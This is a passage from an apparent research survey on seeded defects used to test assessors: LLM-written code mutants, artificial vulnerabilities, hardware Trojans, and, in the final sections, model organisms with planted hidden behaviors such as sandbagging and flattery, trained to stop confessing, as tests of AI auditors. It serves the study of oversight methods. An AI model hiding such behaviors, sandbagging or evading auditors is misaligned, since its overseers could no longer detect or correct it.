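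A model can also be given examples that resemble the code it is changing. SMART, the system in Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, finds these examples by searching 130,000 real bugs and their repairs. In one case, it retrieved a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns, and the model then changed a call to `getRowCount()` in the target program to `getColumnCount()`. A rule that swaps operators would never produce this mistake. SMART also trains the model on mutants that earlier work had matched to real bugs.

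### Showing the writer the tests

Defects that reach a reviewer have usually passed the existing tests. A fault writer that sees the tests can try to write faults that pass them too. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave models a short programming exercise, its correct solution and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the bug was real. The table gives the share of faults attempted by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. HumanEval and MBPP are two collections of exercises.

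| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Model, tests not shown | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Model, tests shown | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model, tests not shown, up to three attempts | 83.5% | 89.4% |
| Model, tests shown, up to three attempts | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Most of the advantage of seeing the tests disappears when the model can try again, because the feedback after a failed attempt includes the test that caught it. Seeing the tests also did not make the successful faults clearly subtler. With or without the tests, the median fault failed roughly 10% to 30% of the hidden tests. The method is therefore an efficient way to get faults that survive testing, but it does not necessarily make them harder for a reviewer to find.

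Some faults passed the hidden tests too. One of the researchers read the 65 such cases from Gemini's first attempts with the tests shown. Nine behaved exactly like the original program, seven depended on an ambiguity in the exercise, and 49 were real bugs. A tester who discards every fault that no test catches would lose these 49, which are probably among the most useful for testing a reviewer.

### Filtering at Meta

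Meta's ACH system shows how much filtering model-written faults can need. It writes privacy faults in the company's apps and then writes tests to catch them. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe three prompts to a single model, Llama 3.1 70B:

- The fault writer sees a class (a unit of code), its tests and an earlier privacy fault, and writes a version with a similar bug.
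- The equivalence judge decides whether the two versions always behave the same way.
- The test writer produces a test that passes on the original and fails on the faulty version.

The first prompt produced 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes. Only 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, and 2,246 of those were identical to the original code. The judge classified 4,660 as different from the original.

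Foster's team checked 381 mutants by hand. In 93 of them, the model had only added a comment, such as one about introducing a bug "by not checking if the user is inactivated", without changing the code. Comments like this misled the judge. By the team's figures, about 26% of the mutants that the judge accepted as different from the original code were equivalent to it.

Stripping out the added comments and discarding identical code reduced that 26% to about 3%. The judge's precision in recognizing equivalent mutants rose from 0.79 to 0.95, and its recall from 0.47 to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute these scores less to the judge's skill than to the mutants, most of which were easy to classify because the model had changed the behavior either obviously or not at all.

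ACH served its purpose well enough, since Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. But they considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, so asking for a certain kind of fault does not guarantee getting it. A tester who needs 50 authorization faults should have someone confirm the type of each.

### Model-written faults in OpenStack

Training on real bugs does not guarantee realistic faults either. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* compares two fine-tuned models with ProFIPy, a rule-based injector, on the cloud platform OpenStack. The models, versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, were trained on 5,007 Python bugs found in released software. All three injected faults into the same 37 functions. ProFIPy's faults caused visible failures in 19 runs, DeepSeek's in 18 and Qwen's in 22.

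The failures themselves were different. The table covers the 20 shared functions in Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines.

| Fault writer | Service crashed at start-up | Operation reported success but left a broken result |
|---|---|---|
| ProFIPy | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen | 5 | 4 |

The two models' faults stopped the service from starting in 11 of 40 runs. Developers would find such a fault the first time they ran the program, so it poorly represents the bugs that the models had learned from. The study attributes the difference partly to the size of the changes. ProFIPy usually altered one expression or statement, while the models often rewrote more of the function. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to run model-written faults before using them, even if each one looks plausible.

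The faults also depend on which model writes them. In Nova, the two models' faults led to the same kind of failure in only 55% of the functions they shared. A suite written by one model therefore reflects that model's tendencies, even when both models have the same training examples and instructions.

### How to measure realism

Most measures of realism compare the effects of a seeded fault with those of a real bug. Wang and colleagues use three. Real-bug detection asks whether the tests that reveal a real bug also detect the mutants. Coupling has the stricter meaning from mutation testing, where the other tests must leave the mutant alive. The Ochiai coefficient measures how far the failing tests overlap:

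Overlap = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real bug)

Suppose a program has eight tests, and a real bug makes tests 1 and 2 fail.

| Mutant | Failing tests | Detected by test 1 or 2 | Coupled | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on every input | 1 to 8 | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Gives a wrong result in one of the bug's two cases | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.71 |
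| Gives a wrong result in both cases | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong result in an unrelated case | 5 | No | No | 0 |

The first mutant counts toward real-bug detection even though it is nothing like the real bug. Real-bug detection also tends to rise with the number of mutants, because each mutant is another chance of a match, but average overlap does not have this problem.

On 1,991 real Java bugs, SMART had a real-bug detection rate of 93%, compared with 58% for LLMut, an earlier system. The average overlap between the tests failed by a mutant and those failed by the real bug was 0.38 for SMART and 0.26 for LLMut. An average of 0.38 means that most of SMART's mutants still fail considerably different tests from the real bug.

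These figures don't measure how the faulty code looks. The third mutant in the table has a perfect overlap, but it might be an absurd line that any reviewer would question, while the real bug is a reasonable-looking condition that misses one case.

OpenAI's classifiers compared edited code with unedited code, so they could have relied on either the bug or traces of editing to tell the two apart. A better test of realism would train a classifier to distinguish code with seeded faults from code with natural defects, using similar programs. If it did no better than chance on new cases, the seeded faults would have no giveaway that this classifier could learn, though a stronger one might still find something. If it did better than chance, the tester would need to find out why, because a harmless difference in formatting could be enough to separate the two groups.

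Szalontai and colleagues tested whether their seeded faults were realistic by training small models to repair them. The models then did better on two other collections of buggy programs, which the team took as evidence of realism. This evidence is weak because the models may have improved simply from being trained to repair short programs, and one of the collections consists of altered exercise solutions rather than bugs from working software.

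Most of these comparisons also use bugs written by people as the standard, which may not suit a test on model-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work that found ten bug patterns in model-written code, distinct from the bugs people write.

### Patching real and artificial vulnerabilities

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) used 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones that imitated them. The artificial ones came from earlier work in which CodeBERT, a small language model, generated thousands of changes to repaired Java functions. Only about 4% of those changes passed an unusually strict check, which required them to reproduce the original vulnerability's test failures down to the same error message. The 41 were chosen from these.

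Garg and Degiovanni asked 14 models to repair vulnerable functions, one at a time. Eight of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%) were repaired by at least one model, but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%) were. They conclude that the models have difficulty with vulnerabilities beyond the patterns they have learned.

Much of the gap comes from 17 artificial vulnerabilities that are variants of just two real ones. No model repaired any of the 17. Without them, the models repaired 10 of 24 artificial vulnerabilities (42%), compared with 53% of the real ones. With only 15 real cases, that difference could easily be chance.

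Still, the artificial cases differed from the real ones in a way that the failing tests could not show. In one real vulnerability, the program hung in an endless loop because it lacked a check. The artificial version also hung, but because the check had the wrong condition. To repair the real fault, a model had to think of the missing check, whereas the artificial one required it to notice that an existing check did not work, so success at one repair is not good evidence of success at the other.

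The models may also have memorized some of the public repairs. For one vulnerability from 2013, all 14 models reproduced the two lines of the official patch exactly. The study provides little evidence about finding vulnerabilities, because the prompt stated that there was one.

### When the writer and the assessor are related

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, used Qwen2.5-32B to insert vulnerabilities into files from GitHub and also tested it as one of five assessors. For each file, the model chose which of 25 common CWE types it could plausibly insert, then rewrote the code to include one, three, five or nine of them. The assessors had to list the types present. The table shows their recall on C files.

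| Assessor | One vulnerability per file | Nine per file |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.0% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, the fault writer | 70.2% | 14.6% |

Pushkar and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to the assessors' tendency to stop after finding a few problems. That may be right, but they don't describe compiling the files or triggering the vulnerabilities. If Qwen2.5-32B inserted only six of the nine vulnerabilities it was asked for, a perfect assessor would get 67% recall. Asking for nine at once probably made such failures more common, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop is due to the assessors.

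The precision figures are also oddly high, at or close to 100% in nearly every condition. Nobody had checked the original files for vulnerabilities, so a correct report of an existing one would have counted as a false alarm. It would be surprising if thousands of files from GitHub contained almost no vulnerabilities that the assessors could recognize. The published results for Mistral on Python are identical to its results on C to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

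Qwen2.5-32B had no obvious advantage in finding the faults it had written. With one vulnerability per file, it had the lowest recall in all four languages. But it may be a weaker assessor than the others, and because it was the only fault writer, the test can't separate its general ability from any effect of having written the faults.

A second writer would make this possible. Here are some invented recall figures for assessors based on two models, A and B.

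| Assessor | Faults written by A | Faults written by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Assessors A and B are equally good on average, but each does better on the faults it wrote. A tester who used only one model's faults would put that model ahead by 15 points. The effect could also be reversed if each model tended to miss the faults it wrote. Adding faults written by people would show whether both models overlook something a person would think of.

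Models from different companies may not be independent, because they may have learned from the same public code. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined bugs and their fixes in the training data of code models. The models tended to reproduce the bugs, even though the fixes appeared more often in the data overall. If two models have learned the same faulty pattern, one may write it and the other may accept it as normal.

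A different bias arises when a tester keeps only the faults that assessor A misses. Assessor A will score badly on them, and assessor B may look better than it is. The rule in the CriticGPT study had a mild form of this effect. Selecting faults this way is harmless for finding A's weaknesses, but the tester should use a separate, unselected set to compare A with B.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* trains a single model to both insert and repair bugs, and the bugs change as the model improves. This is useful for training, but scores from different stages are not comparable because the model faced different bugs at each stage. *SWE-growth* (2026) also starts the bug writer and the repairer from the same base model, but it gives every task to a separate teacher model whose abilities stay fixed. A tester could also use a fixed reference like this to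 tell whether a new batch of faults is harder for assessors in general or only for the one under test.

Faults written by a related model are particularly unlikely to reveal whether an assessor misses errors that the model takes to be correct. When McAleese's team proposed training models to insert bugs, they expected the results to be closer to the assistant's usual output. The style may well be closer, but a model asked for a bug writes something it can recognize as wrong, while its natural errors include code it takes to be right. For example, a model that wrongly believes a library function returns a sorted list will not choose this mistake as a bug to insert. To test an assessor on such errors, the tester has to collect the model's ordinary code and find the mistakes another way, such as by running it against independently written tests.

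## Inserted Trojans as tests of hardware detectors

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, whereas the seeded faults described so far imitate mistakes. Trojans usually stay dormant until a rare condition activates them. Researchers insert them into harmless circuits to test detectors, the assessors that look for such changes.

### Trigger, payload and netlist

A Trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage, such as leaking an encryption key or disabling the chip. In RS232-T1700, a public test design built on a serial-port circuit, about one input in 6 million activates the trigger. The payload then takes over the signal that reports a finished transmission. A million random test inputs would have only about a 15% chance of activating the trigger, so ordinary testing will probably miss the Trojan.

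Engineers describe a circuit in source code, and a synthesis tool converts the code into a gate-level netlist, a list of logic gates and storage elements with the wires that connect them. The tool merges and rearranges logic, so the Trojan is no longer in its own module. Some detectors label each gate in the netlist as clean or malicious, while others classify the circuit as a whole.

Detector developers used to test their tools on Trojans they had made themselves, which made results hard to compare. Trust-Hub, a public collection, gave them shared test material. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) explains how the collection's makers put several Trojans into each host circuit. The name MC8051-T1000, for example, means the first version of Trojan number 10, in its first placement in the 8051 microcontroller. Many designs come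 with a clean copy of the host, and the documentation gives the Trojan's exact location. The makers ask researchers to look up the location only after the detector has produced its results.

### Whether the Trojans would work

In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (2023), Krieg examined 83 of the 106 designs in the TrustHUB collection and concluded that only three were effective hardware Trojans, meaning that they met all four of his criteria.

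| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The host and the Trojan both behave as specified | In wb_conmax-T100, Krieg could not find any input that fires the trigger |
| Maliciousness | The Trojan harms security, and an attacker can set it off | AES-T2300 changes one bit of the encrypted output, for no purpose that Krieg could identify |
| Stealthiness | Designers and testers are unlikely to notice it | AES-T800 adds five files to the original design, one of them named Trojan_Trigger.v |
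| Persistence | It survives synthesis and routine optimization | Several AES designs need an extra output, and if the buyer leaves it unconnected, the tools delete the Trojan as unused logic |

According to Shakya and colleagues, the netlist designs come with input patterns that activate their Trojans. But when Krieg used a solver to search for such inputs, the search failed in almost all cases, which contradicts the documentation. It probably failed because the makers attached many triggers to signals that factory tests cannot control. Such triggers hide a Trojan well, but they can also prevent the attacker from using it.

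The figure of three out of 83 understates the collection's value for some purposes. In Krieg's table of results, 30 designs failed only on correctness. In nine of these, the Trojan worked but the RS232 host could not send data. The maliciousness verdict on AES-T2300 is also debatable, since one wrong bit can garble a whole block of data on decryption.

How much a failure matters depends on the detector. As with Juliet's labels, a revealing file name matters only if the detector can read it. If a trigger cannot fire, a detector that relies on running the circuit cannot pass the test, but one that only examines the wiring can still find the extra gates, though no competent attacker would have added them.

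### Reused host circuits

Trust-Hub has far fewer hosts than Trojans, so the same host can appear in both a detector's training data and its test data. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this overlap using 16 netlists from five host families. These contain 49,124 gates, of which 340 (0.69%) belong to Trojans. The detectors received 36 features for each gate, such as its number of inputs and its distance from the nearest storage element.

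The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. The researchers kept the detectors' settings the same and changed only how they split the gates into training and test sets.

1. They pooled all the gates and divided them at random into ten groups, testing on each group after training on the other nine.
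2. They held out one complete netlist at a time, which could leave other versions of the same host in the training data.
3. They held out every version of one host.

The table shows the results for two detectors, averaged so that each host family counts equally. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean gates that the detector flagged.

| Test gates | Random forest: F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | XGBoost: F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate |
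|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the pool | 0.914 | 85.4% | 0.06% | 0.946 | 93.7% | 0.11% |
| One netlist held out | 0.636 | 57.4% | 0.11% | 0.732 | 72.8% | 0.24% |
| One host family held out | 0.460 | 39.1% | 0.31% | 0.464 | 54.9% | 0.74% |

With pooled gates, the training data includes about nine-tenths of a Trojan's own gates and most of the host around them. Holding out the netlist removes that Trojan, which probably explains much of the first drop. But most hosts still appear in the training data through other netlists in the same family. In the four families with several versions, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in a sibling netlist. The detectors don't use the names, but many of the features they do use stay the same when a Trojan is inserted, so they can recognize ordinary host gates and flag the rest. Holding out the whole family removes this advantage.

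The random forest's average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks Trojan gates above clean ones across all thresholds, fell from 0.978 to 0.577. The drop is therefore not due only to the threshold used for flagging a gate.

Xiao and colleagues caution that five families are too few to support a claim about circuits in general. F1 fell in all five for both detectors, but even this unanimous result gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. Recall on held-out families also differed widely, at 92% to 100% for the host s15850 and 11% to 20% for s38584.

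Krieg had also studied 15 of the netlists in this experiment, and none of them met all four of his criteria. This matters little for the comparison between splits, since a familiar host helps the detector whether or not the trigger can fire, but it makes the scores weaker evidence about real attacks.

The pooled score can be the right one when a company screens new versions of a chip it already knows. The host will be in its training data, so holding out the whole family would be too strict. If the company buys an unfamiliar design, the family result is the relevant one.

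### The cost of false alarms

A detector with a false-alarm rate below 1% can still raise more false alarms than there are Trojan gates, because clean gates outnumber Trojan gates by more than 100 to 1. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, tested three detectors on 11,392 Trust-Hub gates. The published percentages imply 72 Trojan gates and the following counts.

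| Detector | Trojan gates found | Trojan gates missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, an earlier method | 51 | 21 | 399 | 11% |
| XGBoost | 50 | 22 | 54 | 48% |
| Random forest | 38 | 34 | 27 | 58% |

XGBoost raised 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates. At that rate, an engineer would have to check about 4,700 Trojan-free gates in a design with a million gates. The split was random, so the detectors may have benefited from seeing the same host designs in training, and the rate could be higher on a new design. Accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a tool that flagged nothing would classify about 99.4% of these gates correctly.

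Even a detector with high recall on unfamiliar hosts can raise many false alarms. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, a detector based on a graph neural network, which found 98.47% of Trojan gates when tested on host families left out of its training. SALTY avoided the steep drop seen in the host experiment, which suggests that a richer description of the circuit can help. But it also flagged 1.86% of clean gates. With 158 clean gates for every Trojan gate, that makes nearly three false alarms per Trojan gate, or a precision of about 25%.

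### Blind mixtures of clean and infected circuits

Developers who test a detector on Trust-Hub circuits usually know that a circuit contains a Trojan and where it is. Newer tests try to reproduce the uncertainty of a company inspecting a chip, which doesn't know whether the chip contains a Trojan or where one would be.

The design-software company Cadence organized a test of Trojan detectors for a contest at the 2025 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design. The hidden test set had 40 infected and 20 clean netlists, and the organizers had described the ten types of Trojan in advance. Contestants earned two points for a correct verdict on a circuit. If the circuit was infected, they also earned their F1 score for locating the Trojan's gates. The top five teams averaged an F1 of 0.886 on the infected circuits but correctly identified only 70% of the clean ones.

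Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, later reached an F1 of 0.957 and cleared 19 of the 20 clean circuits with a short list of fixed rules. Each rule matches the structure of one known type of Trojan, except for one rule that covers two similar types. This is a good way to find those ten types, but the test can't show how the rules would handle others. The organizers had also revealed by then which of the hidden circuits were infected. Every contestant flagged the same circuit labeled clean that the rules did, so its label is worth rechecking, as Juliet's labels were when good analyzers disagreed with them.

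Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024), in *The Seeker's Dilemma*, went further by disguising the circuits. They rewrote eight small circuits, some infected and some clean, in 18 ways each, changing the arrangement of gates but not the circuit's function. A detector's developer sends its verdicts to an outside judge, who returns only the totals of right and wrong answers. The researchers propose keeping the answers secret for three years and forbidding repeated submissions, which would let someone work them out.

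A detector called HW2VEC, trained on Trust-Hub designs, found nearly all the Trojans before the rewriting. Afterwards it found between 0% and 80% of them, depending on the circuit and the method of rewriting. When the team added 16 clean circuits to its training data, it found only 0% to 20%, but it also raised fewer false alarms on clean circuits. A test set with only infected circuits would have made the first version look better, because it could not have measured false alarms.

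The team combines the two kinds of error into one score:

Confidence = (1 − share of clean circuits flagged) / (1/α + share of infected circuits missed)

The user chooses α, which sets how much more a missed Trojan counts than a false alarm. With α = 10, a perfect detector scores 10, one that flags every circuit scores 0, and one that passes every circuit scores 0.91. The best existing tool averaged 5.55 and the worst 1.31, not much better than passing every circuit. The score does not account for how common Trojans are, so it does not give the probability that a flagged circuit is infected.

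### Industrial designs and generated Trojans

Trust-Hub's largest circuits have tens of thousands of gates, whereas a modern chip has millions. For *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) built designs with up to 1.78 million nodes and used them to test detectors trained on Trust-Hub. HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs. A newer tool, NetVGE, could, but its accuracy was only 49% to 70%, and it flagged part of the affected region without isolating the trigger.

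These results measure whether a detector can handle a large design and transfer what it learned from small ones. They may somewhat understate detectors' performance, because the insertion software favored placements it rated as hard to detect. The inserted payloads are also harmless stand-ins, so the test does not measure whether a detector recognizes actual damage. NetVGE comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so an outside team should repeat the comparison.

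Language models can generate Trojans in large numbers. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to insert four kinds of Trojan into about 4,000 designs, producing more than 17,000 infected versions with every line of code labelled. A script then removed comments and variable names that revealed the Trojans. The best detectors reached an F1 of 0.99 for deciding whether a design was infected.

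By comparison, a detector that flagged every design would have 80% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.89, because about 80% of the designs are infected. GPT-4o scored 0.96 without any training for the task. The Trojans may have been obvious, or GPT-4o may have recognized patterns typical of the model that wrote them, which comes from the same company.

Reusing host designs could also have raised the score. The paper reports an 80/20 split but does not say whether all versions of a design stayed on the same side of it. If the researchers divided the versions at random, more than 99% of those in the test set would have had another version of the same design in the training set.

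### What "representative" means when someone is hiding the fault

For accidental defects, a representative suite contains each kind of defect about as often as real code does. The assessor's average recall on the suite therefore estimates the share of natural defects it will find. Leaving out a very rare kind hardly changes the estimate.

There are no data on how often each kind of Trojan occurs in practice. As of 2023, Krieg knew of no reported real attack, so the test designs rest on assumptions about what an attacker would do. Shakya and colleagues write that "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." Even a record of past attacks would help only partly, because the next attacker can study the detectors first and choose a Trojan they are likely to miss.

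Suppose a detector finds 95% of the Trojans of each of nine types and 10% of those of a tenth. Its average recall on a suite with equal numbers of each type is 86.5%, but an attacker who knows about the gap will use the tenth type and face only a 10% chance of detection. The lowest recall for any type is therefore more informative than the average. Even the lowest may overstate how well the detector would do against an attacker, who can use a type that nobody thought to include in the suite. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the buyer uses has a harder task, but can practice on any public detector.

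A fixed suite also doesn't measure how much attackers improve with feedback. In *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models produced working Trojans that the detector missed in 12.5% of attempts. This rose to 36% when the models could revise their Trojans after learning the detector's result.

A Trojan suite can still be realistic in the sense that a capable attacker could use every Trojan in it. Krieg's criteria help because they exclude Trojans that could never activate or that the design tools would delete. The tester also has to specify who the attacker is. A dishonest supplier can change the source code, while a dishonest factory can alter the finished layout. A test on netlists doesn't measure whether a detector would catch changes made after the designer hands over the netlist.

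## Planted behaviors as tests of AI model auditors

When the artefact under test is an AI model, the defect is a hidden behavior, such as favoring one country's interests, and the assessor is an auditor who questions the model or examines its internals. To test the auditor, researchers train a known behavior into a model and see whether the auditor can identify it. They call the trained model a model organism, after the animals biologists study as stand-ins for other species.

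An auditor describes the behavior it finds in words because, unlike a code reviewer, it has no faulty line to point to. A judge, usually another AI model, then decides whether the description matches what the researchers planted.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, which Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of the four other teams that investigated the model found the goal.

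*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets stricter rules for finding models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. To win, the investigators had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%, with understandable evidence for each accusation. They tried ten detection methods, but none reliably identified the sandbaggers, according to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

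People can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic team had an agent play the game from Marks's study. The agent won 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when the team ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

### AuditBench

One model with one hidden goal is a very small test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models covering 14 behaviors, all built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviors include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and inventing citations about AI safety. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

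The team planted every behavior in two ways:

- Transcripts: the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: the model trained on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who observed the behavior in PRISM-4.

Many of the models then admitted the behavior when asked, so the team collected confessions and rewrote them to remove the admission. The team trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and others with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the suite, they reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO.

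The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which makes the model continue many passages of plain text outside the chat format. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that pushes the model's internal state toward honesty. The agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with that tool, partly because the model then often reported faults it did not have.

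Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. Each behavior appears in four models, so an agent that always submitted the same ten behaviors from the published list would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without any investigation. AuditBench's agent did not receive the list, but an auditor that recognized the suite from its training data could use this strategy. Wrong guesses carry no penalty and every model has a planted behavior, so the score is a form of recall and the suite provides no false-alarm rate.

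Like Juliet, AuditBench contained unintended defects that an auditor would have earned no credit for reporting. Sheshadri's team scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in 20.3% of them the model had continued past its answer and invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models, whose training data contained a mistake that caused the behavior. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

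### How much the planting method matters

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that had only imitated the rewritten answers, compared with 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models that had gone through KTO.

The difference is larger for the best tool, which succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models, while the published figures imply about 31% on transcript-trained ones. The overall 58.0% is an average of these two results, so it depends on the suite having equal numbers of both kinds of model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same pattern for a method for finding the main direction in which training changed a model's weights. The method greatly improved results on document-trained models, but results on transcript-trained ones stayed near the baseline.

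The best tool probably does well on document-trained models because they repeat their training documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, examined smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although the prompts had not introduced either. The model with the flattery behavior, for example, was asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book and replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalized praise.

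A member of the AuditBench team replied that the main results came from the Llama models, and that the Qwen models' unusual chat format probably explained some of the other damage Arcadia had found. The 15.2% figure may therefore not apply to the Llama models. But even occasional leaks would help a tool that has a model continue plain text, and a model that developed a bad habit in ordinary training would have no documents about the habit to repeat.

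### Traces inside the model

Planting can also leave marks in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow subject. They looked for the marks as follows:

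1. Give the original model and the fine-tuned one the same 10,000 pieces of text, unrelated to the planted subject.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words, and also add it to the model's activations while it writes, to see what it writes about.

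For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the words included "culinary". A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent with only chat access did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. The method therefore seems to detect narrow training rather than bad behavior. An auditor could use it to score well on planted behaviors but have no comparable advantage in finding one that arose during broad training. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the behavior appeared, which an auditor may not have.

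### The Model Organism Lottery

Some planted behaviors might be easier to find simply because the models display them more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted the same behaviors by seven methods and adjusted the training until the models displayed them about equally often. The behaviors were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

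Six of the methods trained a finished model on transcripts, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the behavior to data the model's developers had used in an earlier stage of training, which is closer to how a behavior might arise naturally. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the first ones' answers. The table shows how often an auditor named the behavior with the help of an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations.

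| How the model acquired the behavior | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over the methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, behavior worked into the developers' data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Models that display a behavior equally often can thus differ several-fold in how easily this tool reveals it. Chance in training probably does not explain the difference, since reordering the training data had little effect in the one family where the team tried it. The methods also had no dependable ranking, because a method that made one behavior easy to find could make another hard to find, and the order changed with the base model.

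The models have about a billion parameters, roughly a seventieth the size of AuditBench's, and larger models may behave differently. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models built in many ways and reporting how strongly each model displays its planted behavior.

### Checking a model organism before use

In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed comparing every model organism with its original model before using it in a test. They set three requirements:

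- The behavior appears when its trigger is present and not otherwise.
- The model keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
- Its output looks natural. A classifier that tries to tell its written reasoning from the original model's should be right only about half the time, and the words decoded from its activations should not reveal the planted subject.

Earlier developers mostly checked the first requirement. Wang and colleagues credit AuditBench with checking only that one, which slightly understates what the current version of its paper reports. Sheshadri's team also tested how well three of the retrained models followed instructions and found that they kept 95.4% of the original model's performance.

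The extra checks can reveal serious damage. Two of the cake-baking models from the *Lottery* study displayed their behavior equally often, at 71%, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The evidence is mixed on whether damage makes a model easier to audit. Across 19 *Lottery* models, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with a tool that decodes activations into words (a rank correlation of 0.76). In a new set of medical models, those with a planted gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). A tester therefore can't correct for damage by always adjusting scores in the same direction. These correlations also don't prove that the damage caused the differences.

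To repair a damaged model, Wang's team average its weights with the original's:

New weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The planted behavior is at full strength at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. In a model with a planted bias toward aggressive treatment of young patients, the bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but it was too weak to use at q = 0.6. As q fell and the model moved closer to the original, its medical accuracy steadily recovered and its reasoning became more natural.

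Researchers disagree about another remedy, mixing unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues found that even a little weakened the traces, and they advise using as much as possible while the model still learns the behavior. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, the added data made the behavior clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Wang's team advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because it made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. A tester who mixes in unrelated data should measure its effect on each model.

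### From planted to natural misbehavior

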